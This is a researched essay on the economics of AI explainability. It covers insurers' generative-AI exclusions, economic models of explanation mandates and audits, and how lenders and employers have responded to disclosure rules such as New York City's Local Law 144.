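Firms insure themselves against lawsuits, so some of the price of opacity should appear in what insurers charge. In the United States, many insurers have instead started to exclude certain AI risks. In January 2026 three standard exclusions became available from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes wording that insurers across the country use. They attach to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each:

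| Form | What it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. These records count filings rather than policies, and an insurer does not have to use a form it files. A lawyer told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers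 apply the exclusions until customers renew their policies.

These numbers overstate how much the exclusions would affect the bank. A general liability policy would not normally cover a wrongly refused loan anyway, because the refusal injures nobody physically and damages no property. The bank would instead claim on its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its services. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading to those policies too.

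A lot then depends on how the policy defines AI. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes definitions that cover models trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses". A language model that reads loan files clearly fits. A scoring model only produces a number, which seems a strained reading of "responses", though an insurer might argue for it. A bank that replaces its scoring model with a language model could therefore lose cover. One presenter at an industry event warned that some wording could amount to "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

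The exclusions depend on whether a system used generative AI, so they don't reward firms for being able to explain their decisions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wants a more nuanced approach. The criticism is fair, although Marsh earns money by arranging cover.

Exclusions can even make good records a disadvantage in a coverage dispute. American courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. If the bank's logs don't show whether the language model influenced a refusal, the insurer may be unable to prove it and have to pay. If complete logs show that it did, the insurer could decline the claim. Keeping poor records would still be unwise, because the bank needs good ones to defend itself against the applicant, and because many courts read "arising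 out of" so broadly that a slight connection to the model can trigger the exclusion.

### What specialist insurers look at

Some insurers sell cover for the risks that others exclude. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. A developer might promise its customers that a fraud detector will catch a certain share of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re covers the developer's losses if the detector falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched liability cover in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It tests a model before insuring it, and the policy pays out if the model later performs worse, for instance if a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, ties its insurance to a standard for AI agents. Auditors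 check the developer's controls, including its logs, and testers repeatedly try to make the agent fail.

All three mainly want to know how often a system goes wrong. An example with invented figures shows why this information is worth paying for. Half the developers in a market each have a 1% chance of causing a €1 million claim in a year, and the other half each have a 5% chance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, fair premiums would be €10,000 and €50,000. An insurer that cannot tell the developers apart has to charge everyone €30,000. The safer developers find this too expensive and stop buying insurance, and the premium rises towards €50,000. If a €5,000 test identifies the safer developers, each of them pays €15,000 in total instead of €30,000.

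The insurance industry describes the real market in similar terms. The Geneva Association (2026), the industry's research body, names information asymmetry and very large possible losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Insurance News quotes its finding that missing loss data and legal uncertainty also raise underwriting costs, which limits how much cover is available and affordable. Yet 63% of executives in a survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO wanted insurance against AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

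### Does an explanation lower the premium?

Nobody seems to have published evidence that explainability earns firms better insurance terms. There is no public price list with a discount for interpretable models, and no study that compares the premiums or limits of firms that can explain their systems with those of firms that can't. Part of the reason is how companies sell this insurance. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no "admitted" product replaced the excluded cover. Admitted insurers hold a state licence and generally have to file their prices with the regulator. Specialists outside that system usually don't, so the public can't check what they reward.

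There is a good argument that explanations should not matter much to an insurer. It needs to know how often claims will occur and how large they will be, and it can learn both without knowing why any particular error happened. Car insurers do well without knowing how each driver thinks. If a model makes 50 errors in 10,000 realistic tests, the insurer can estimate the error rate at 0.5%, with a margin of about 0.14 percentage points either way. An explanation would not narrow that margin, and it might be wrong. In the Stanford tests of credit models, LIME's reasons were barely better than chance. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re similarly holds that pricing requires testing the model with real-world inputs, under deliberate attack, and again whenever the developer updates it.

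The argument is weaker where the future differs from the tests. A new system has no loss record, and an update makes the old record less useful. Tests also provide little evidence about whether many systems will fail together. Suppose 200 banks use models that each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €100,000 claim. If the faults are independent, the insurer expects two claims a year and will almost never see more than eight. If all 200 banks use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average cost is still €200,000 a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of a €20 million bill. Someone who understood what the model relied on might notice that danger before it appeared in the loss data.

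Explanations can also reduce the cost of a claim after it is made. Under the new EU directive, the maker of the insulin app needs evidence to rebut a presumption, and without it the insurer pays more. The same evidence helps an insurer recover money from another firm in the chain. So testing probably affects the initial premium more, while logs and explanations affect what the insurer later pays out. If insurers see that difference in their claims, their prices should eventually reflect it. The Commission must report on the directive by December 2030, including on the availability of product liability insurance.

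### Rules for insurers' own models

Insurers also use AI to set premiums, detect fraud and decide claims, and they have to explain those uses to regulators. In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states. The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that each state can choose to issue. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with stronger controls where customers could suffer more harm. One factor the insurer should weigh is how well it can explain a result to the affected customer. Where appropriate, its contracts with outside developers should let it audit them and require them to cooperate with regulators.

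Regulators have since tried out a tool for checking what insurers do. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) describes the tool as a set of templates and checklists covering an insurer's AI systems and how the insurer manages their risks, including risks to its own finances. NAIC (2026) scheduled the pilot for January to September 2026, and Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* reports that the participating states planned monthly calls to avoid sending insurers duplicate requests. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026), Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, explained that regulators begin with general questions and ask more detailed ones depending on the answers. This keeps the cost down for insurers that use little AI.

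One open question in the pilot was whether to include generalised linear models, the standard statistical method for pricing insurance. Including them would make insurers document many models that are usually easy to interpret, but leaving them out would give insurers a small incentive to keep using them.

The insurer's answers to the regulator remain confidential, so a driver whose premium doubles doesn't see them, even if the insurer passes a share of the compliance cost on to her.

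Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* notes that insurance departments do not directly regulate the companies that sell data and models to insurers. An NAIC working group has been considering a model law that could require these companies to hold licences, and Fenwick advises insurers to prepare for standards on explainability.

Colorado goes further than the bulletin. A 2021 law, separate from the state's new AI act, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or models in ways that discriminate unfairly. Detailed rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The insurer must document its models and have a process for giving customers the information they need to act on an unfavourable decision. It has this duty even if it bought the model from someone else.

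In the EU, the AI Act classifies AI used to price life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority covered most of the remaining uses, such as car insurance and claims handling, in an August 2025 opinion. The opinion creates no new law, but it sets out how national supervisors should apply existing rules. They should expect insurers to be able to explain results in terms suited to the audience, with more detail for a supervisor than for a customer. An insurer can compensate for a hard-to-explain model with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. It could therefore keep a black-box claims model and bear the cost of its opacity by paying staff to review its decisions.

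## What economic models predict when explanations are mandatory

A law that makes firms explain their AI systems also changes how they compete, how closely they check those systems and what applicants do to get accepted. Economists study these effects with formal models in which each player makes its best choice given what the others will do. Requiring more explanation can backfire in all four models of explanation rules covered here, but their conclusions differ considerably, mainly because their assumptions differ about what explaining costs and who uses the explanation.

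### Full explanations and price competition

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as loans from an automated lender. A regulator first sets a level of explanation between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Under a mandate, both firms must provide that level. Under an optional rule, each firm chooses between that level and no explanation. Explanations cost the firms nothing under either rule. The firms then choose their quality, and finally their prices.

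Customers differ in how much they value quality and in what kind of explanation suits them. One firm might list the factors that lowered a score, while the other describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Apart from a fixed amount that is the same at both firms, a customer's gain from buying is:

$$\theta q - p - t(1-\xi)d$$

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much she values quality, p is the price and ξ is the level of explanation. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the firm's kind of explanation is from the kind she wants. The worst possible mismatch lowers her utility by t when ξ is 0.

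As ξ rises, the mismatch matters less. At full explanation it disappears, so the customer is equally happy with either firm's explanations. This benefits her directly, and it also gives her one less reason to stay with a particular firm, so the firms compete harder on price. If they offer equal quality and opposite kinds of explanation, the model gives a price of t(1 − ξ). With t at €100, the price is €100 without explanations, €50 at the halfway level and €10 at 90%. At full explanation it would be zero, because the model has no cost per customer, but the firms would still have to pay for quality. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a full mandate could drive both firms out of the market, which would also hurt customers.

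That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Customers gain from lower prices as long as the firms stay, and the firms can avoid a price war without leaving if one offers high quality at a high price and the other offers basic quality at half that price. Both firms make a profit this way in the model's own solution for a market divided by quality. Mohammadi and colleagues rule this outcome out when customers care a lot about explanations or quality is expensive, but the limit they use seems to come from the case in which only one firm explains, which a mandate forbids. It is safer to conclude that full explanations remove one difference between products and reduce profits.

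An optional rule can keep products more varied than a mandate does. If the regulator asks for full explanations, the higher-quality firm may provide them while the other provides none. Even so, in the main model a mandate never produces lower total welfare than an optional rule, provided the regulator picks the best level of explanation for each, which is sometimes less than full. The two rules do equally well when customers care little about explanations or quality is cheap, because both firms then explain voluntarily. In those markets, taxpayers would pay to enforce a mandate that adds no benefit.

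### Audits that encourage hiding

The explanations in the model of Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, help a firm and its regulator rather than customers. The firm's algorithm may break the rules without the firm knowing. The firm first chooses how explainable to make the algorithm. It then decides how much effort to put into complying, while the regulator decides how often to audit. The firm wants to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

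$$C(x) + \Psi(x,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm's explainability, x, higher or lower than it would otherwise be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of checking and correcting the algorithm until it complies with probability p. The last term is the expected fine, which is the probability of misconduct (1 − p) times the probability of an audit (m) times the probability that the audit detects the misconduct (η) times the fine (F).

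Explainability makes a firm's own checks cheaper, but it can make misconduct easier for an auditor to find. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 20% chance of being audited, and is fined €10 million if the auditor finds misconduct. Making its model more explainable costs €20,000 and saves €50,000 on internal checks. If this raises the auditor's detection rate from 50% to 60%, the expected fine rises by €20,000, and the bank is €10,000 better off. If the detection rate rises to 90%, the expected fine rises by €80,000, and the bank is €50,000 worse off. In that case, the bank would leave the model as it is, and might even pay to make it harder to understand.

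Firms have less reason to hide misconduct when audits are good at detecting it. Lambin and Raizonville consider a case in which the fine is four times the harm to society. If audits already detect 80% of misconduct, the firm invests in explainability as long as moving a tenth of the way up the explainability scale raises the detection rate by no more than about 5 percentage points. If audits detect only 50%, the limit is 1.25 points. If audits would initially detect nothing, the regulator doesn't audit and the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

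Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides whom to audit helps if the regulator takes explainability as a sign of compliance and audits firms with more explainable algorithms less. But the regulator may audit them more, because misconduct is easier to prove in a system it can understand. Firms that expect this will invest less in explainability. This risk is greatest when fines are small and explainability helps auditors much more than it helps the firm.

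Lambin and Raizonville suggest that where audits lead firms to hide, regulators should consider a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all. The minimum standard makes more sense because, in their basic model, firms comply only to avoid the fine, so they would make no effort without audits. A firm that hides from audits may still break the rules less often than a firm that is never audited. Lambin and Raizonville also expect firms to invest much more in explainability if they have to prove their innocence, which the EU's new product liability directive sometimes requires.

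### Simple models or audited complex ones

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares banning opaque lending models with auditing them. The regulator first either limits the lender to a simple model or allows any model that passes an audit. The lender then builds the model it prefers within those limits. This study is separate from the Stanford tests of explanation tools, which Blattner also worked on.

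The key assumption is that the regulator cannot take in all of a complex model. It sees only a summary, which shows how the scores vary with a few inputs. The audit requires those relationships to match the regulator's wishes and lets the lender choose everything else about the model. With a simple model, the regulator controls everything, but the predictions are worse.

Let f be the score the lender would like to use and f\* the score the regulator would prefer. The audit uses a few inputs x₁, and the simple model uses a few inputs x₂. The regulator does better with an audited complex model if:

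$$\min_{\beta} E\big[(f - f^{*} - x_1\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta} E\big[(f^{*} - x_2\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the audit fails to capture. The right side is what the regulator loses when a simple model replaces its ideal one. If the audit misses 10 units of disagreement and the regulator would lose 40 by using a simple model, the regulator should allow complex models. If the audit misses 50, the regulator should require simple ones. Banning complex models therefore makes sense when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's in ways that a short summary cannot reveal, or when simple models predict nearly as well.

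Blattner and colleagues also show that the regulator does better with a targeted audit, which picks the inputs that best reveal the disagreement. Many explanation tools instead pick the inputs that best summarise the model as a whole. If the concern is race, the audit should look at inputs that differ between racial groups, even if they predict repayment less well.

They tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees with 518 inputs, while the simple model and the audits used five inputs each. The inputs in the general audit were mostly records of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever fallen behind. The targeted audit replaced some of these with the average credit card limit and recent card use. The table shows the results when a lender approves everyone with a predicted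 repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 percentage points | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | Close to 0 | 0.103 |

Both audited models were fairer and more accurate than the simple one. Even the simple model the regulator itself would have chosen left a gap of 1.0 points and had a larger error (0.114).

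In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict defaults in a recession. The complex model with a targeted audit had a squared error of 0.156 in the recession, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. The lender cared mostly about good times. Weighted by the lender's priorities, the audited model's error was 0.131, which was better than the regulator's simple model (0.142) but worse than a simple model the lender chose (0.123). Whether the lender welcomes audits therefore depends on how much say it would have over the choice of a simple model.

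In this study, the regulator has the lender's data, knows which relationship to demand for each input, and can estimate which applicants belong to a minority. Real regulators often lack some of this. The audit also does not tell a refused applicant why the bank refused her, so it cannot replace the letter.

Rudin's point that a fully faithful explanation would have to reproduce the model also matters for how such rules are worded. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that no short explanation of a complex model can satisfy a law that demands "full explainability" without stating how much error it accepts.

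### Applicants who learn the rule

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models what happens when people change their behaviour after learning how an algorithm works. In the model, an employer wants to hire talented applicants but cannot observe talent. It can see whether an applicant has a qualification, which makes any employee more productive and is easier for talented people to obtain. It can also see a trait that is more common among talented people but does not affect their productivity, much as app logins might correlate with repaying a loan.

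If the employer keeps its hiring rule secret, applicants decide whether to get the qualification without knowing which trait counts, and the employer then chooses whom to hire. If it publishes the rule, applicants see it before they act. They all acquire the trait because doing so costs almost nothing, and it then stops helping the employer choose whom to hire.

The employer sometimes gains from publishing its hiring rule. While the trait the rule rewards is secret, many talented applicants get hired because of it and skip the qualification. Once the rule is public and everybody has acquired the trait, talented applicants need the qualification to stand out. The employer can then identify them more reliably, or at least hire people who are better trained. Applicants often lose when the employer gains, because they have to pay for the qualification.

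An example based on the formulas of Wang and colleagues shows how much the gains depend on the cost of a training course. A firm offering short contracts at a wage of €10,000 has 100 applicants, half of them talented. A talented employee produces €15,000 and an untalented one produces nothing, but the course adds €5,000 to anyone's output. Of the talented applicants, 80% have the secret trait, compared with 20% of the others. The table shows the gains in thousands of euros, with the cost of the course deducted from the applicants' wages.

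| Cost of the course | Rule secret: firm + applicants = total | Rule published: firm + applicants = total |
|---|---|---|
| €500 for talented applicants, €1,000 for others | 350 + 425 = 775 | 250 + 925 = 1,175 |
| €5,000 for talented applicants, over €10,000 for others | 100 + 500 = 600 | 500 + 250 = 750 |
| Over €10,000 for everyone | 100 + 500 = 600 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

When the course is cheap, everyone takes it whether or not the rule is secret. With a secret rule, the firm hires only the 50 applicants who have the trait. With a published rule, it can't tell applicants apart, but it hires all 100 because the average applicant produces enough to justify the wage. Publishing raises the total gain by €400,000 but costs the firm €100,000, so the firm would not publish voluntarily, and a mandate raises welfare.

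When only talented applicants can afford the course, the firm gains €400,000 by publishing and needs no mandate. The 50 talented applicants take the course, and the firm hires exactly those people. Applicants as a group lose €250,000.

When the course costs everyone more than the wage, nobody takes it. Publishing the rule removes the only useful information the firm had. The average applicant produces €7,500 and costs €10,000, so the firm hires no one, and the mandate eliminates the entire €600,000.

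The example probably exaggerates both the benefits and the dangers of ordinary explanation laws. The firm publishes its complete rule, whereas a US lender has to give only a few main reasons, and only to the people it refuses. Applicants in the example also have no other job to go to, so hiring someone who produces €5,000 counts as a gain for society, even though a real applicant might have produced more elsewhere.

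*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that when people can manipulate a system, greater transparency makes the firm less willing to offer "recourse", which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get a better result. A law that requires firms to reveal more of their models could therefore leave a rejected loan applicant with less practical advice.

### A 2026 model of search rankings

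In the hiring example, publishing the rule changes what applicants do. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) studies a case in which publishing the rule also changes the algorithm itself. An online platform sells a familiar product and a new one that pays it a higher commission. The platform knows which of the two suits each shopper better, and it designs the algorithm that decides which one she sees first. She then either buys that product or spends time looking at the other.

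If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by always showing the profitable product first, so a shopper can't tell from its position whether it suits her. If shoppers understand the algorithm, the platform can use the top position to inform them. When a shopper is moderately optimistic about the new product, the platform makes the top position a sign that the product suits her, so she is more likely to see the right product first and is better off.

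When shoppers doubt the new product, transparency can hurt them. The platform may show the familiar product first to people the new one would suit better, because those who understand the algorithm take this as a hint to keep looking. Shoppers without time to do so end up with the product that suits them less.

More transparency can also cancel the benefit. If the platform can send separate recommendations through an algorithm that shoppers understand, it no longer needs to use the top position to inform them, so it goes back to showing the profitable product first. Shoppers are then no better off than they would be with a secret algorithm. In this model, the benefit of a transparency rule depends on which algorithm it covers.

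### Costs, misreadings and people outside the market

Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explaining is free, which affects their results more than they acknowledge. They argue that a fixed cost would change nothing in a market divided by quality, because the firms earn the same whether both explain or neither does. But with a fixed cost, both firms could avoid that cost by dropping explanations together. Each might still explain for fear of losing customers to the other, but they could no longer be relied on to do so without a mandate.

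The models also assume that explaining decisions doesn't reduce their quality. Zhang found in a retail trial that it can, although the one-sentence rule still earned 38 cents more per customer than mailing the discount to everyone. Zhang also showed that a firm earns more by learning a simple rule directly from its data than by building a black box and simplifying it afterwards. A firm that knows about a mandate in advance can therefore comply at a lower cost.

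Auditing a complex model would add another fixed cost, which would burden small lenders most, so some of them would do better with a simple model even if the audit worked perfectly.

In the hiring example, the firm may publish its rule even when explaining it costs more than society gains. When only talented applicants can afford the course, publishing raises the total gain by €150,000 before the cost of explaining, but the firm gains €400,000. If explaining cost €300,000, the firm would still publish, and the total gain would be €150,000 lower than with a secret rule.

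Misreading an explanation can do just as much damage. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) points out that when an explanation leaves out details of the model, people may misunderstand it and act against their own interests. Suppose some talented applicants read the published rule, think the trait alone will get them hired and skip the course. Each talented applicant who takes the course adds €15,000 to the total (€20,000 of output minus €5,000 for the course), so if more than ten of the 50 skip it, the total falls below the €600,000 that the secret rule produced.

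The other models mostly leave such mistakes out. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that customers benefit from every increase in explanation, so even an explanation that only sounds convincing would count as a gain. Lambin and Raizonville assume that auditors sometimes miss misconduct but never accuse an innocent firm. If auditors misread explanations and fined innocent firms, even honest firms would have a reason to keep their algorithms opaque. In Blattner and colleagues' study, a misleading summary would lead the regulator to restrict the wrong inputs, which would make simple models more attractive.

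The models also differ in whose losses they include. Mohammadi and colleagues include only the two firms and their customers, and every customer buys from one of them, so applicants whom both lenders refuse by mistake are left out. Neither lender earns anything by explaining such a refusal, so the case for a mandate is stronger for such applicants than their results suggest. Lambin and Raizonville do count harm to outsiders, but the firm in their model responds to that harm only through the fine, so the fine has to reflect it. The regulator in the study by Blattner and colleagues can take anyone's losses into account, as it did for minority applicants, but only if it knows what to look for.

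Harm to outsiders could even reverse the result of the hiring example. When the course is cheap, publishing the rule leads the firm to hire 40 more untalented people. If the job is driving a delivery van and each of them causes more than €10,000 of damage to other road users, the mandate's gain of €400,000 becomes a loss. When only talented applicants can afford the course, publishing the rule makes the roads safer, because the firm no longer hires the ten untalented drivers who had the secret trait.

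## How firms have responded to disclosure and explanation rules

Economic theory predicts that a duty to explain can push firms to use weaker models or to conceal how they use models. The best evidence on weaker models comes from American lending, and the best on concealment comes from a New York City law on hiring software. In both cases it is hard to tell what firms would have done without the rule.

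### Lenders and simpler models

Financial firms do not generally avoid AI that they cannot explain. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire in a 2026 survey by two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, told a UK Parliament committee that in an earlier survey only 34% of managers felt they fully understood their models' complexities.

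These surveys cover every use of AI, including many that involve no decision about a customer. Lending is more sensitive than those uses. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that a forum launched by the regulators is examining credit assessment as one of the high-stakes areas with new "edge cases".

American financial firms started using machine learning to detect fraud decades ago but have been much slower to use it to decide who gets a loan. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions among large US banks, attributes this to regulatory and technical considerations. Many lenders still use logistic regression, although more banks are adopting machine learning as the tools improve.

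The gap between fraud and lending may exist because the duty to give reasons held lenders back. A bank that blocks a card payment does not normally have to send an adverse action notice. But other differences could also explain the gap. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, so a model that picks up new patterns is worth more in fraud detection. A bank also learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, but may wait two years to find out whether a loan goes bad.

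FinRegLab reports that adoption of machine learning was slow, particularly among banks. Online lenders that are not banks must send the same notices, but federal supervisors examine banks' models far more closely. If the notices were the main obstacle, both groups should have been equally slow, so most of the delay probably comes from having to explain models to supervisors. WatersTechnology's *Show your workings*, an undated trade-press article, also attributes the delay to the difficulty of explaining machine learning to regulators and senior managers. However, online lenders are also younger and have fewer old systems to replace, which may explain some of the difference.

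Some of the caution has little to do with rules. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research on banks and supervisors to show that financial institutions often choose simple algorithms because their staff find them easy to work with. A more complex model can also improve accuracy too little to justify retraining those staff. The banks that FinRegLab consulted also have a reason to emphasise regulatory obstacles, because they want regulators to become comfortable with machine learning.

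Banks that adopt machine learning often use a restricted form of it. Some limit the depth of the decision trees or the number of layers in a neural network so that the model is easier to follow, while others add a separate explanation method. Banks also retrain credit models in batches, rather than letting them learn continuously from each new case, so that they can check each version before using it. The models therefore adapt more slowly when a recession changes who defaults, but a careful bank might check each version even if no law required it.

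Explanation rules are even less likely to be the reason banks have not widely adopted generative AI for credit decisions. FinRegLab found that banks hold back because they fear risks they cannot manage, and it lists errors and inconsistent answers among the technology's problems. A model that approves an application and later refuses the same one would be unsuitable for lending even if banks did not have to give reasons.

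*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the legal duty remained in force after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. Banks are adopting more machine learning under the same duty, so it seems to delay complex models rather than prevent their use. A more lenient federal government may also have encouraged banks, so the increase in adoption does not prove that explanations have become cheaper.

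### AI products withheld in the EU

Companies have delayed or withheld several well-known AI products in Europe. Critics of EU regulation often cite these cases together, but the rules behind them differed.

| Product | What happened | Main rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Launched in the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Privacy |
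| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | Privacy |

Apple said it delayed its AI features on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. Its behaviour fits that explanation, because it released the same features months earlier on Macs in the EU, which the law's duties did not cover. But Apple was also fighting the law, so it had an interest in showing Europeans what they were losing because of it. Many Europeans lost less than the delay suggests, because the features initially worked only in English, and the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived at the same time as the EU launch.

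Meta was concerned about whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' data. That dispute would have arisen even without a right to an explanation.

The dispute over ChatGPT in Italy comes closest to a case about transparency. The Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data. To lift its order, it required, among other things, a public notice describing how that processing worked. OpenAI met enough of the conditions for ChatGPT to return within weeks. The notice described the system in general but did not explain specific results to individuals.

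None of these cases shows that a duty to explain decisions kept a product out of Europe. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and all four products are general assistants or models, not systems for deciding who gets a loan or a job. The Act could still have effects that firms do not announce. In the EU's cost study, some firms said they might avoid regulated uses altogether, and a small developer that drops a recruitment tool has no reason to publicize the decision.

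### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission a yearly audit for bias by race and sex, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not require employers to explain individual rejections, but it is one of the few AI disclosure rules whose results outsiders have checked.

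For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer's website in October and November 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These low numbers do not show that most employers broke the law, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a software score, years of experience and exam results, weighted 34%, 33% and 33%. The law applies because the score counts for more than either other factor. If the weights were 33%, 33% and 34%, the law would not apply, provided that the score never overruled a conclusion based on other factors. The software is the same in both cases, and outsiders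 cannot see the weights.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on behalf of the researchers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no such tools, while others may have arranged their hiring to stay outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied with the law. Their method also missed notices that employers emailed to people after they applied, and most employers in their sample hire Cornell University students.

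There is better evidence that some employers withheld audits they already had. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of systems the law covered and then declined to publish them. The published audits also look suspiciously good. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.67. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said many tools on the market fail this test.

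Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The maximum fine for each violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 can comply fully by publishing its audit, but the audit would then be public evidence that the employer may have broken federal law.

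The chance of a fine was small in any case. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17. City hotline staff also misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. DLA Piper is a law firm that sells advice to employers, but these figures come from the Comptroller. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

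Weak enforcement may therefore explain the poor response just as well as any flaw in the disclosure rules does. The law also probably made more information public, since few employers would have published a bias audit voluntarily. The evidence that it pushed employers towards less capable tools is very limited: one employer that replied had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in the city but kept them elsewhere.

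### Human reviewers who change nothing

The GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision applies only if the decision is "solely" automated, so an employer can try to avoid it by having a person review each decision. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and pays reviewers €30 an hour. If they spend ten minutes on each application, the review costs €50,000. If they look at the score for 20 seconds and click "confirm", it costs about €1,700. The quicker review doesn't improve any decisions, but outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from the slower one.

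Courts can reject a firm's claim that people meaningfully reviewed its automated decisions. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the review was much more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the decisions. The drivers had the backing of a union and a campaign group, but rejected job applicants usually have neither and may never learn how long anyone spent reviewing their applications.

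Nobody seems to have counted how many firms use reviewers in this way. The presence of a human reviewer is weak evidence of it, because firms also keep people in charge for other reasons. In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Trades involve no refused customer who could demand an explanation, so these banks must have another reason, most likely fear of expensive mistakes.

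Adding a token human reviewer no longer helps a consumer lender in the EU avoid explanation rules, because Górski notes that the consumer credit directive also covers partly automated assessments. Employers screening job applicants still have an incentive to add one until the AI Act's rules apply.

### Explanations that do not help

A firm can also send every explanation the law demands without helping the applicant understand the decision. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". Some applicants learn only that the bank used an AI system, while others receive formulas and weights with no explanation of how they apply to their own circumstances. Both responses cost the bank little, because it can send everyone nearly the same text or copy its software's output.

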